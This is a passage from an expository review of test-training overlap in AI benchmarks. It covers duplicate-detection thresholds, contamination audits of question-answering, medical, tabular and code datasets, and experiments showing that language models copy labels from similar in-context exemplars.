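In one MBPP pair, for example, the test item is a request for a function to "flatten a given nested list structure", which means turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. The training item is a program that does this, with a comment describing its input and output. The request and the comment share only "a" and "list" out of 21 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.10. The code also differs, since the test solution uses a loop and the training program calls itself. Code-clone detection, which is meant to recognise copied programs even after someone renames the variables, therefore has little matching code to detect.

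The figures measure how well the filters catch duplicates that remained after Olmo's developers had decontaminated their data, not the share of all duplicates they catch. The earlier decontamination may have removed the easiest matches, and a filter will naturally do badly on pairs that a similar filter has already let through. The judges' mistakes also lower the percentages a little, because a filter gets no credit for correctly ignoring a pair that isn't a duplicate. But if a fifth of the CodeForces pairs were mistakes, and the filters had ignored all of them, the combined figure would rise only from 10.87% to 13.6%. It is hard to dispute the main finding that a training set can pass every one of these filters and still contain many problems that match the test in substance.

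### Where recent audits draw the line

Every graded measure needs a threshold above which two items count as a match, and researchers have not settled on one. Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 0.8. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) used 0.9 in *MedAgent-R1*, a paper on a medical question-answering system, and read the flagged pairs. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 0.95 in *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* and also compared the answers.

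| Audit | Threshold | Further condition | Matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.8 on bigram overlap, Jaccard, TF-IDF cosine and LSA cosine | None | 0 of 110 test questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Embedding cosine above 0.9 | Manual review | 12 pairs flagged, 4 removed |
| Zeng and colleagues | Embedding cosine of at least 0.95, or sequence ratio of at least 0.9 | More than half of the correct answer set in common | 2 of 2,147 test queries in one setting, 0 in five others |

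The numbers in the second column are not on a common scale. The two questions about Max would score just below 0.8 on Jaccard similarity and bigram overlap, so an audit with that threshold would not count them as near-duplicates, but they would just reach 0.9 on the sequence ratio. Cosine similarity also depends on the encoder, so 0.8 may indicate a duplicate under one encoder and only a related topic under another. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, the closest training query had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.62, which they attributed to shared topics. With the encoder that Spiesberger and colleagues used, the highest similarity for any item in MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, was about 0.4.

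Zhao and colleagues tested a system that learns chess openings from videos. Their conclusion depends less on the threshold than it seems to. When they compared the 110 test questions with 174 training questions, 90% of the test questions had a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 or less to their closest match. Most of the test questions are therefore probably not near-copies of the training questions' wording.

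Their comparison with video subtitles is weaker. They cut the subtitles into chunks of 220 tokens, which are much longer than a typical question. If a question has 30 distinct words and a chunk has 120, the Jaccard similarity can't exceed 0.25, even when the chunk contains the entire question. They were therefore almost certain to find no score of 0.8 on that measure. Each test question also comes with a picture of the board, which none of the four measures takes into account, so they could miss two questions about the same position that are worded differently.

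By contrast, a pair that meets both conditions of Zeng and colleagues' strict rule is very likely a real duplicate, but the rule can miss paraphrases. Their system finds the database tables and columns that a question needs, and they trained it on questions that a language model wrote about the same databases. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.90 that needs exactly the same tables would not count as a duplicate, although it could teach the system the answer. They got better evidence against memorisation from a separate experiment, in which they removed BEAVER, a collection of business databases, from the training data. In one version of the test, the system still found 44.3% of the relevant tables in its top ten results, compared with 48.4% after full training and 12.5% before training.

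### Stock phrasing and different answers

Raising a threshold removes false positives only if real duplicates score higher than look-alikes, and in some fields they often don't. Many medical exam questions begin with a clinical vignette, a short, formulaic description of a patient. Of the 12 pairs that Chen and colleagues flagged with a cosine above 0.9, eight shared only generic phrasing such as "A 45-year-old male presents with...". They removed the other four from the training data as a precaution, and their results did not change. An 8-gram rule has the same problem, because two vignettes about different diseases can easily open with the same eight words. TF-IDF reduces the problem by giving little weight to words that occur in most questions.

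*Med42* (Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues, 2024) reports similar cases at a lower threshold of 0.8. Its rule flagged 5.7% of the test questions in MedQA, a set of US-style medical exam questions, and 0.4% of those in PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. Some flagged items reworded a training question. Others were long cases that shared much of their wording with a training case but ended in a different question.

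Removing all the flagged items changed the accuracy of the two larger models by less than one percentage point on every benchmark. This is weak evidence that duplicates don't matter. The better of the two models fell from 61.5% to 61.0% on MedQA, which implies that it scored about 9 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. That gap is uncertain because only 73 questions were flagged, and those questions may be easier. If the gap is real, flagged questions that only look like duplicates could be diluting a larger effect from the true duplicates.

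One flagged pair concerns the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to rate consciousness after a head injury by adding points for eye opening, speech and movement. The training patient opens the eyes in response to pain (2 points), uses inappropriate words (3) and moves to locate the pain (5). The test patient opens the eyes in response to speech (3), uses inappropriate words (3) and withdraws from the pain (4). Both total 10, so a model that copied the number would get the test question right without adding anything up. A model that copied the option letter would get it wrong, because 10 is option c in the training question and option b in the test question. If the test patient had instead moved to locate the pain, the wording would be even closer to that of the training question, but the total would be 11 and copying the number would fail too.

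Similarity between questions can therefore bias scores in either direction. A model that relies on similar examples may score too high when the answers match, because copying earns points the benchmark isn't meant to award, and too low when the answers differ. Suppose a rule flags 100 test items, and the closest training item has the same answer for 60 of them. A program that only copies would score 60% on the flagged items, because it would get those 60 right and the other 40 wrong.

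Zeng and colleagues compared answers as well as questions, which separates the two groups. A matching answer is stronger evidence that two questions ask for the same fact when more answers are possible. If half the answers in a benchmark are "yes" and half are "no", two unrelated questions have the same answer half the time. But two similar questions that both have the answer "Jason Marsden" almost certainly ask for the same fact.

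## Audits of benchmarks: how often test items repeat training items

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues published an audit of question-answering benchmarks that later audits build on. They examined three datasets of short factual questions: Natural Questions; TriviaQA, which comes from trivia websites; and WebQuestions, a smaller set of search queries. For each, they counted how many test answers and how many test questions also occur in the training set.

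Lewis and colleagues used human annotators to count repeated questions, because many unrelated questions share an answer such as "2011" and a program that matches answers can't tell them apart. They drew 1,000 test questions at random from each dataset. For each test question, a program listed the training questions whose answer matched the test answer, contained it or was contained in it, keeping at most the 50 that shared the most words with the test question. Three expert annotators then marked whether any listed question was a paraphrase of the test question with the same answer. A test question with no candidates counted as new.

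Searching by answer finds pairs that a search by wording would miss, such as the two Lindisfarne questions. It cannot find duplicates whose answers are recorded in completely different forms, so the counts may be slightly low. Two annotators labelled the same 100 questions and agreed on 93% of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.85.

| Dataset | Test answers that also occur in training | Test questions repeated in training |
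| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% |

The figures in the last column are based on samples of 1,000, so they are accurate to within about 3 percentage points. TriviaQA has the most repeated answers partly because it accepts an average of 13.7 versions of each answer, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions. The WebQuestions figure is surprisingly high for a training set of 3,778 questions, about a twentieth the size of the other two. Its questions must cover far fewer topics, since such a small training set would otherwise contain few matches.

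### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on repeated questions, on new questions whose answer occurs in the training set, and on questions with a new answer. FiD, RAG and DPR look up Wikipedia passages before they answer, while T5-11B and BART answer from their weights alone. The last two rows are baselines that copy the answer to the closest training question, which the dense version finds with embeddings and the other with TF-IDF. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer in Natural Questions.

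| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer in training set | New answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy baseline, dense | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Copy baseline, TF-IDF | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

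The three groups make up 32.5%, 31.1% and 36.4% of the test questions. (The middle figure is the 63.6% with a repeated answer minus the 32.5% that are repeated questions.) Weighting DPR's three scores by these shares gives roughly its total:

0.325 × 69.4 + 0.311 × 34.6 + 0.364 × 19.3 = 22.6 + 10.8 + 7.0 = 40.3.

Repeated questions are only a third of the test but account for 22.6 of about 40 points, or 56% of DPR's correct answers. The reported total is 41.3, but a difference of one point is within the sampling error of the annotated questions.

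On the repeated questions, the dense copy baseline ties with DPR and scores within two points of FiD. FiD, the best system in the table, leads the baseline by 24.7 points overall, but only about 0.6 of those points come from repeated questions. A third of the benchmark therefore barely distinguishes FiD from a program that only copies. Repeated questions can also favour a weaker system, since T5-11B scores highest on them but trails FiD by almost 15 points overall.

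BART scored 26.5% overall but correctly answered fewer than one in a hundred questions with new answers. The overall score alone could therefore lead a reader to overestimate how well BART answers factual questions of this kind. The dense copy baseline beat BART on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

When a test question repeats a training question, both can have the same odd label. The WebQuestions test set includes "where is isthmus of panama located on the map?", and the training set has the same question without the last three words. Both list Costa Rica as an answer. A system that copies the training answer therefore gets credit for Costa Rica, though few people who know the region would give that answer first.

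### New combinations of familiar parts

Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, broke questions into question words, verbs, named entities and other details, then grouped test questions by which of these parts occur in the training set. One group contains new combinations of familiar parts. For example, every part of "When is the next scandal episode coming out" occurs in the training set, but no training question contains them all. Another group contains questions that name an entity missing from the training set. Four expert annotators checked the groups.

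FiD scored 78.9% on repeated questions in Natural Questions, 47.7% on questions with a new entity and 40.0% on new combinations. Having seen all the parts of a question separately evidently helped much less than having seen the question itself. New names were less of an obstacle than one might expect, since 73% of FiD's answers stayed the same when Liu, Lewis and colleagues replaced the unfamiliar name with a familiar one in 100 questions and in the passages that FiD read.

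T5-11B, which answers without reading any passages, scored lower on questions with new entities (12.6%) than on those with new combinations (17.5%). Of its answers to new combinations, 63.2% occurred in the training data, which Liu, Lewis and colleagues take as a sign that it falls back on the answers to superficially similar training questions. This evidence is modest, because a perfect system would also give many answers that occur in the training set. By the counts in the 2020 audit, about 46% of the correct answers to non-repeated questions occur there.

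### Long answers

ELI5 takes its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people write answers of a paragraph or more. Its creators had tried to remove overlapping questions with TF-IDF. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) found that their system, which led the public leaderboard, did about as well with random Wikipedia passages as with relevant ones. They suspected that similar training questions had made the passages unnecessary.

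Researchers retrieved the seven closest training questions for each of 300 questions from the validation set, which is held out much like a test set. Three crowd workers rated each pair as a paraphrase, a related question or neither. For 81% of the validation questions, at least one of the seven was a paraphrase, and every question had at least one related question in the training set.

The 81% is less certain than the figures for Natural Questions. The crowd workers' agreement was only fair (kappa 0.29), and a classifier trained on duplicate questions from Quora found a paraphrase for just 46% of the same 300 questions. When Krishna and colleagues checked the human labels, they saw that the classifier often missed paraphrases with very different wording, so the true share is probably closer to 81%. Even 46% would be higher than the share in any of the three short-question datasets.

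Copying training answers also scored well on ELI5. A program that returned the longest answer to any of the seven closest training questions scored 21.1 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Two earlier systems that wrote their own answers scored 16.1 and 18.5. But a program that repeated the question five times scored 20.0, so a high ROUGE-L score is poor evidence of a good answer.

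The leading system scored almost the same on questions with a paraphrase in training (24.3) as on those without one (24.8). This may be because the scoring doesn't separate good answers from bad ones, which can hide the effect of even heavy overlap with the training set. The group without paraphrases also had only 53 questions.

### Generated puzzles and the unit of counting

The bAbI figures given earlier come from *StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022). In task 17, which is about the relative positions of objects, 23.2% of test items repeat training items. In task 19, which is about finding a path, 80.2% do. Several systems score above 97% on both tasks, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the dataset, including these repeats.

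The repeats explain little of the score on task 17. One system scored 97.8% there. Even if it got every repeated item right, it must have scored at least

(97.8 − 23.2) / (100 − 23.2) = 97.1%

on the others. On task 19, another system scored only 49.8%. Since 80.2% of the items had a match in training, it must have failed on at least 30% of the test despite having trained on matching items.

The high scores are more likely due to how similar the puzzles are. Every story uses the same four names and only four spatial relations, so even an item that repeats nothing exactly is very close to many training items. StepGame, which Shi and colleagues made as a replacement, has 26 names, eight relations and up to ten reasoning steps. These allow 10,400 one-step puzzles, before any variation in wording, and more than 23 million two-step ones. A system called TPR-RNN averaged 98.8% on the two bAbI tasks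 but 40.8% on StepGame puzzles of one to five steps. Some of that drop is unrelated to overlap, because the StepGame test stories contain distracting sentences that the training stories lack.

Measured overlap can vary almost a thousandfold depending on what an auditor counts as an item. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) examines a dataset in which people rate how similar two sentences are under a stated condition. In this dataset, 40.75% of the test conditions and 27.08% of the test sentences also occur in the training set, but only 0.38% of the sentence pairs and 0.042% of the complete items (two items) do. The rating depends on both sentences and the condition, so the figure for complete items is the one to compare with the repeated questions in Natural Questions. A repeated condition might still help a system slightly if ratings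 under that condition tend to be high or low regardless of the sentences.

### Medicine, mathematics, tables and code

A developer who uses only official training sets can still train on test items, because one dataset's training set may contain items from another's test set. *MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa et al., 2026), a company lab's paper on small medical models, reports finding MedQA training questions in MedXpertQA's test set and MedMCQA questions in AfriMedQA's test set. In all, string matching flagged 157 of 14,223 test questions, or 1.1%.

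Most of the flagged questions came from MMLU-Health, the medical part of a broad exam benchmark. It had 125 of the 157, which is 11.5% of its questions. String matching flagged only three MedQA questions (0.24%), whereas Christophe and colleagues flagged 5.7% using embeddings and different training data. String matching would miss most reworded questions, so the low counts are not strong evidence that the other medical benchmarks are free of overlap.

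Some audits find almost no overlap. *LARK* (2026) compares 811 maths and science test problems with a pool of training problems and finds no exact matches. Of the 811, 31 had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.4 to a training problem. These 31 pairs were checked by hand, and in none of them would the training answer solve the test problem. This makes verbatim leakage unlikely but doesn't rule out reworded problems.

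*One Offset, Many Models* (2026) flags a test item if it shares a run of 13 words with a public training corpus. This rule flagged 98% of the items in ContractNLI, 69% in ANLI, 10% in MMLU and less than 5% in 38 other benchmarks. ContractNLI asks whether a statement follows from a contract, and the shared run may come from the contract rather than the statement, so the 98% doesn't mean that 98% of the answers leaked.

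Overlap between test and training items is a more serious problem for language models that make predictions from tables. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) searched the roughly four million web tables used to train Tabula-8B for items from the benchmark datasets on which the model did best. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on one dataset that asks whether a woman is in the labour force, given facts such as her age and number of children. All 753 rows of that dataset were in the training tables with their answers, with one column renamed from "kids618" to "k618".

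Another dataset lists exercise-bike workouts and asks for the day of the week, given the date. The search found none of its rows in the training tables, but the tables still contain its answers. For one test date, 30 November 2021, the search found 844 records containing both that date and the word "Tuesday", including records of transit delays in Toronto. A model could have memorised the pairing from such unrelated tables, and comparing whole rows would not reveal this.

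Gorla and Puduppully found some form of contamination in eight of the ten datasets with the highest scores. This share can't be generalized to all 165 datasets in their evaluation, because they searched where they most expected to find contamination. They also could not search all of the training tables exhaustively, so a dataset in which they found no contamination may still be contaminated.

Code datasets overlap because many of them come from GitHub. In *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*, Hernández López, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared five task datasets with CodeSearchNet, a large collection that developers often use to pre-train code models. Near-copies of CodeSearchNet items made up 22.4%, 14.8% and 13.6% of the test sets in three of the datasets, and less than 5% of all items in the other two. Allamanis studied near-copies within a single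 dataset, but these are shared between datasets, so removing duplicates from each dataset separately would leave them in place.

### Why a gap between subsets can mislead

As the invented benchmark showed, the gap in accuracy between repeated and new items doesn't measure the effect of repetition, because one group may be easier anyway. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, should be rarer among the questions with new answers. Those questions may be harder for any system, even one that has never seen the training set.

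For systems that retrieve and read passages, part of the accuracy gap between repeated and new questions could come from easier searches. In Natural Questions, DPR retrieved a passage containing the answer among its top 20 results for 89.5% of repeated questions, compared with about 75% for questions with new combinations or new entities. These systems may also answer a repeated question correctly by reading the answer in a passage rather than remembering it from the training set.

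Liu, Lewis and colleagues also tested whether repeated questions are easier only because they follow more common patterns, such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]". FiD was more accurate on common patterns, but these were about equally frequent in all three groups, so they can't explain the gap. Among new combinations, accuracy was lower when the question named a more common entity. For example, when asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD gave the number of farms, 2.2 million, because its search had returned many similar passages about American agriculture.

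Removing repeated items from a benchmark can lower the scores of systems that gained nothing from the repetition. *FlexiSLM* (2026) describes a speech model whose training data contain some of the questions in two spoken benchmarks, including "What language do Chechens speak?" Most of the systems compared scored lower after these questions were removed from the benchmarks, probably because the questions were about common facts and were easy for all the systems.

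Vitabile and colleagues also tested the models they started from, so we can examine the medical audit more closely. If every question counts equally in the MMLU-Health score, their figures imply the following accuracies for the smaller model.

| Model | 125 flagged questions | Other 964 questions | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before the medical training | 91% | 70% | 21 points |
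| MedPsy-1.7B, after it | 93% | 81% | 11 points |

The 11-point gap in the second row is weak evidence of memorisation, because the gap was larger before the model had trained on the overlapping data, and the training helped far more on the other questions. Repetition may still have had an effect. Qwen3's earlier training may have included the same public questions, and a model that already gets 91% right has little room to improve.

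A model that has not seen the suspect data gives a better comparison. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) flags 23.3% of the questions in SLAKE-En, a benchmark about medical images, because their images closely resemble some in a public collection. The four models tested sometimes gave the correct answer a higher probability on the flagged questions and sometimes a lower one. An older model that the paper treats as uncontaminated also showed a small gap between flagged and unflagged questions, the same size as the gap for one of the four.

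Gorla and Puduppully used the same idea and found a clearer difference. They trained a comparison model on general instructions and on the format of questions that ask which quarter of the range a number falls in, but not on Tabula-8B's tables. On 12 datasets of stock and other financial prices, where they had documented leaks of this type of data, Tabula-8B beat always guessing the most common answer by 66.1 points, and the comparison model beat it by 48.2. On 14 other datasets, the two models' leads were almost equal, at 6.5 and 6.7 points. The 17.9-point gap on financial data is consistent with Tabula-8B having memorised prices, but the comparison model achieved most of the same lead over guessing without training on those tables.

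The cleanest design keeps the test items fixed and changes only the training data. Hernández López and colleagues trained two versions of each code model from scratch on about 129,000 pieces of code. In one version's data, 29,000 pieces overlapped with the task datasets, while the other version had unrelated code in their place. They then trained both versions on each task and compared them on the same duplicated test items, so differences in item difficulty could not affect the result.

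When fine-tuning updated all the weights, the version that had seen the duplicates led by only 0.1 to 1.3 points on four tasks, a statistically significant difference on two of them. Methods that leave most of the weights unchanged preserved more of the advantage. With prefix tuning, one such method, the lead in translating Java code into C# was 11.3 points (70.0 against 58.8). In these experiments, nearly a quarter of the pre-training set overlapped with the task datasets, probably a much larger share than in the training data of a general language model.

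## Prompt experiments: when a model copies the answer of a similar exemplar

Hernández López and colleagues had to train every model twice to measure how overlapping training data affected its score. The same kind of experiment takes far less compute with a prompt. A researcher can place a copy of the test item among the exemplars, change the copy's label, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

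*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model tends to repeat the answer of an exemplar that closely resembles the test item, and calls this the copying effect. One test item is a customer review saying that a player may be cool but costs too much. An exemplar in the prompt contains the sentence "This player is not worth any price." The model answered "great" when that exemplar was labelled "great" and "terrible" when it was labelled "terrible".

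The first experiment compared correct labels with random ones. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, classified 84.4% of the customer reviews correctly with 16 randomly selected exemplars, and 82.3% when their labels were random. With nearest-neighbour selection, random labels reduced accuracy much more.

In a second experiment, one exemplar repeated the test review word for word, with either the right or the wrong label. The table shows how often the prediction matched that exemplar's label.

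| Label on the identical exemplar | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |
| Both combined | 82.3% | 88.0% |

The first row is weak evidence of copying by itself, because GPT-J gets most of these reviews right anyway. The second row is stronger evidence. There are only two labels, so a model that ignored the identical exemplar would still give its wrong label about 16% of the time, but GPT-J gave it 74% of the time. Changing one label out of 16 cut its accuracy from 90.8% to 26.1%.

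A simple model turns these figures into a rate of copying. Suppose GPT-J copies the label with probability c, and otherwise judges the review itself and is right with probability a. Then

c + (1 − c) × a = 0.908 when the label is correct, and

c + (1 − c) × (1 − a) = 0.739 when it is wrong.

Adding the two equations gives 1 + c = 1.647, so c is about 0.65. For GPT-NeoX it is 0.76. The calculation assumes that a model copies wrong labels as readily as right ones, which may not be true.

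Lyu and colleagues' inference method may also have encouraged copying. They used "channel" inference, which measures how probable the review is after each label, whereas the usual method measures how probable each label is after the review. If the prompt already contains the same review after the label "great", a model may assign the review a higher probability after "great" simply because this repeats a sequence in the prompt.

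### One copy or four

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) gave Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models ten exemplars from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The exact test sentence appeared among the ten zero, one or four times. The labels were normal, flipped (so that "negative" meant positive) or arbitrary letters, and the correct answer always followed the same scheme as the exemplars. When the test sentence was among the exemplars, a model could therefore have scored 100% by copying its label.

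A single copy raised accuracy for flipped and arbitrary labels, but not for normal ones, where accuracy was already high. None of the three labelling schemes reached 100% with one copy, but all did with four, and the models then hardly differed. Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not a nearest-neighbour predictor. They consider it sensible not to rely on a single example, since it might have the wrong label.

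These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who also found that models sometimes reject the label of an identical exemplar. The two studies suggest that one matching exemplar strongly influences the answer and that several determine it. Nearest-neighbour selection can supply several, since a repeated question in Natural Questions has nearly three training duplicates on average. Neither study tested factual questions, however, so the number of matches needed to determine the answer may be different for them.

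An exemplar's position also matters. In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues switched from normal to flipped labels partway through the prompt, or the reverse, and compared predictions once the model had seen equal numbers of each. The predictions favoured whichever type of label came last. A near-duplicate placed just before the test question may therefore have more influence than one at the start of the prompt.

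Results from Kossen and colleagues also limit what one can conclude from GPT-J's insensitivity to random labels. With up to 140 randomly selected exemplars from SST-2, random labels lowered the largest Llama 2 model's score by 34.8 percentage points. Labels on dissimilar exemplars therefore do affect predictions, but it takes many such exemplars to match the effect that one very similar exemplar can have.

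### How attention can copy a label

These language models are transformers, which use a calculation called attention to move information between positions in a text. The units that perform this calculation are called attention heads. An idealised head works as follows.

1. At the end of the prompt, where the answer is due, the head computes a vector q that represents what it is looking for. For each exemplar i it computes a key kᵢ, which represents the exemplar's text, and a value vᵢ, which carries its label.
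2. It scores each exemplar by the dot product sᵢ = q · kᵢ, which is high when the exemplar resembles the test item.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).
4. It outputs the weighted sum Σ wᵢvᵢ, and so passes on mostly the labels of the exemplars with the largest weights.

This is a vote in which similar exemplars count for more. The exponential in step 3 turns a moderate lead in similarity into a large lead in weight. Suppose the prompt has ten exemplars, and any copy of the test item scores 4 points higher than the exemplars that aren't copies. A single copy gets 54.6 / (54.6 + 9), or 86% of the weight. Four copies together get 97%. If all ten exemplars score the same, each gets 10%. The 4-point lead is invented, but the pattern resembles what Kossen and colleagues observed.

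A real transformer has many heads in many layers, and it adds each head's output to what it has already computed from the test item. That earlier computation can outweigh the exemplars' vote, which would explain why one copy doesn't always decide the answer.

Lyu and colleagues tested this mechanism by setting to zero the weights of the attention heads most responsible for copying in GPT-J. They cite earlier work by Olsson and others, who found heads that search the prompt for an earlier token similar to the current one and copy whatever followed it. The exemplars had random labels, so copying could only add noise. Zeroing the heads raised accuracy, especially when the exemplars were nearest neighbours. Accuracy rose much less when the exemplars used synonyms of the labels, such as "good" where the model had to answer "great", which suggests that part of the copying is literal repetition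 of a word.

### Comparison with simple classifiers

*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three small language models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B, with two much simpler programs that used the same exemplars. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the exemplars' labels. The other was logistic regression, which gives each word a weight fitted to the exemplars by gradient descent, a method that reduces error in small steps. The comparison bears on a dispute about how in-context learning works, because some theoretical papers argue that transformers carry out a form of gradient descent on their exemplars. The paper appeared in January 2026, but its models are older; GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B came out in 2024.

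With a single exemplar, the nearest-neighbour classifier is a copy baseline, so its accuracy (third column) is the share of test items that have the same label as their closest training item.

| Dataset | Possible labels | Nearest exemplar has the right label | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 85% | 83% | 84% | 85% |
| News Category | 10 | 80% | 86% | 81% | 73% |
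| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 2 | 69% | 74% | 58% | 41% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 68% | 92% | 80% | 94% |
| AuTexTification (human or machine text) | 2 | 54% | 52% | 55% | 54% |
| SemEval-2019 (tweets) | 4 | 39% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

On AG News, a program that copies one label does as well as any of the three language models. The dataset contains many reports of the same events. For the test headline "Airlines Agree to Cuts at O'Hare", the closest training item has the identical headline, and eight of the next nine are about the same flight cuts.

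On SST-2, the models did not just copy the nearest exemplar's label. That label was wrong for 32% of the test items, yet GPT-4o-mini got only 8% of all items wrong. Even if all its errors fell on items where the label was wrong, it answered at least three quarters of those items correctly. The same calculation gives at least 81% for Qwen-7B and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-J, by contrast, followed a wrong label 74% of the time. Newer models may copy less, but the tests also differed. GPT-J saw an identical text with a false label, while the other models saw exemplars that were merely similar to the test item, and most of their labels were presumably correct for their own text. A model that doesn't copy the label of a loosely similar review might still copy that of an identical one.

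Narnoli and Surdeanu measured agreement between the models' and classifiers' answers with Cohen's kappa. For GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour classifier with ten exemplars, kappa was 0.87 on AG News and close to zero on AuTexTification. Two accurate systems will often agree because both are right, but if their errors were unrelated, their accuracies of 88% and 89% on AG News would give a kappa of only about 0.72. The remaining agreement could come from copying, or from ambiguous articles that both systems get wrong.

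Narnoli and Surdeanu propose that models behave like nearest-neighbour classifiers when the exemplars are relevant, and fall back on knowledge in their weights when they are not. They had a person rate the exemplars' relevance and found that datasets with more relevant exemplars also had higher agreement, with a correlation of 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini at 20 exemplars. This is suggestive, but with only six datasets it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Implicit Prompts also fits the pattern poorly. With a single exemplar, it had the highest relevance of any dataset (0.96) but a kappa of only 0.19.

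The evidence that models fall back on stored knowledge is stronger. The models beat both classifiers by a wide margin on SST-2, and Narnoli and Surdeanu also compared the models' answers with poor exemplars to their answers with none. Falling back helps only if the model has relevant knowledge. On AuTexTification, where exemplars were also a poor guide, the models did little better than chance.

Their other conclusion, that in-context learning is closer to nearest-neighbour voting than to gradient descent, rests on small differences. Averaged over the six datasets, GPT-4o-mini's kappa with ten exemplars was 0.49 for the nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.48 for logistic regression. For Llama-3.1-8B with 20 exemplars, logistic regression had the higher kappa, 0.61 against 0.56. The two classifiers also represented texts differently, one with embeddings and the other with word weights, so even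 a large difference would have been hard to interpret.

### When the similar exemplar has a different answer

Whether copying raises or lowers a score depends on how often the copied answer is right. Let m be the share of test items whose closest exemplar has the correct answer. With c and a as before, and assuming that copying is unrelated to whether the label is right,

accuracy = c × m + (1 − c) × a.

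Copying therefore changes accuracy by c × (m − a), where c is how often the model copies, m is how often the exemplar's answer is correct for the test item, and a is the model's accuracy without copying. For near-duplicates, m is close to 1, so copying almost always helps. On SST-2, m is 0.68, so a model that could correctly classify 92% of those reviews unaided would score only 76% if it copied as often as GPT-J did.

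In *Investigating Prompting Techniques for Zero- and Few-Shot Visual Question Answering*, Awal, Zhang and Agrawal (2023) noticed that models answering questions about images repeated the answers of very similar exemplars and did worse as a result. They therefore excluded exemplars with a similarity above 0.6 when choosing five for each question by the cosine similarity of the questions' embeddings. For most of the models, the exemplars included only text, not the images.

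For a question such as "What color is the floor?", the training set may contain exactly the same question about another room. Its similarity is 1, the highest possible, but its answer describes a different floor. The wording of the question is almost no help in predicting the answer, because the answer depends on an image that isn't used to compute the similarity score.

Awal and colleagues give no figures comparing scores with and without the limit, so they observed this effect but did not measure it. Their other results suggest that the remaining exemplars mainly taught the models to answer briefly. On AOKVQA, a benchmark that requires everyday knowledge, exemplars raised the LLaVa model's score by 7.9 points. When another language model first shortened LLaVa's answers to the expected form, exemplars lowered the score by 4.8 points.

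Lyu and colleagues measured harm more directly by using exemplars with random labels, so that similarity could not predict the label. The exemplars were sentences from a large collection of unlabelled text. On the customer reviews, GPT-J scored 77.8% with randomly chosen sentences and 62.1% with the sentences closest to the test review. To weaken the copying, they replaced each close sentence with a sentence next to it in the original document and each label with a synonym. The score then rose to 80.1%.

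With GPT-NeoX, however, the closest sentences did better than random ones, averaging 55.1% against 50.5% across six datasets, even though both had random labels. Similar text can evidently help a model in other ways, perhaps by showing it what kind of text to expect, and this benefit sometimes outweighs the harm from copied labels.

### Fine-tuning can make copying more or less likely

In the experiments so far, the models' weights stayed fixed. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, April 2026) studied how fine-tuning a model on prompts that contain exemplars changes the way it uses them. The researchers tested four open models from 2024, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The main task was translation from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian or Tamil, and each training prompt included up to five example translations. The training regimes differed only in how the researchers chose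 those examples.

| Exemplars during fine-tuning | Test items without a close exemplar | Test items with a close exemplar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Accurate | Little benefit from the exemplar, and often worse than a model fine-tuned without exemplars |
| Most similar | Usually the least accurate | Accurate |
| Contrasting (a mixture of both) | Competitive | Among the most accurate |

In the contrasting regime, half the prompts had random exemplars, a quarter had the most similar ones, and a quarter had one similar exemplar among random ones. The last kind should matter because it forces the model to find the relevant exemplar within the prompt. But a mixture of only the first two kinds did about equally well once the researchers left out the artificial paraphrases described below.

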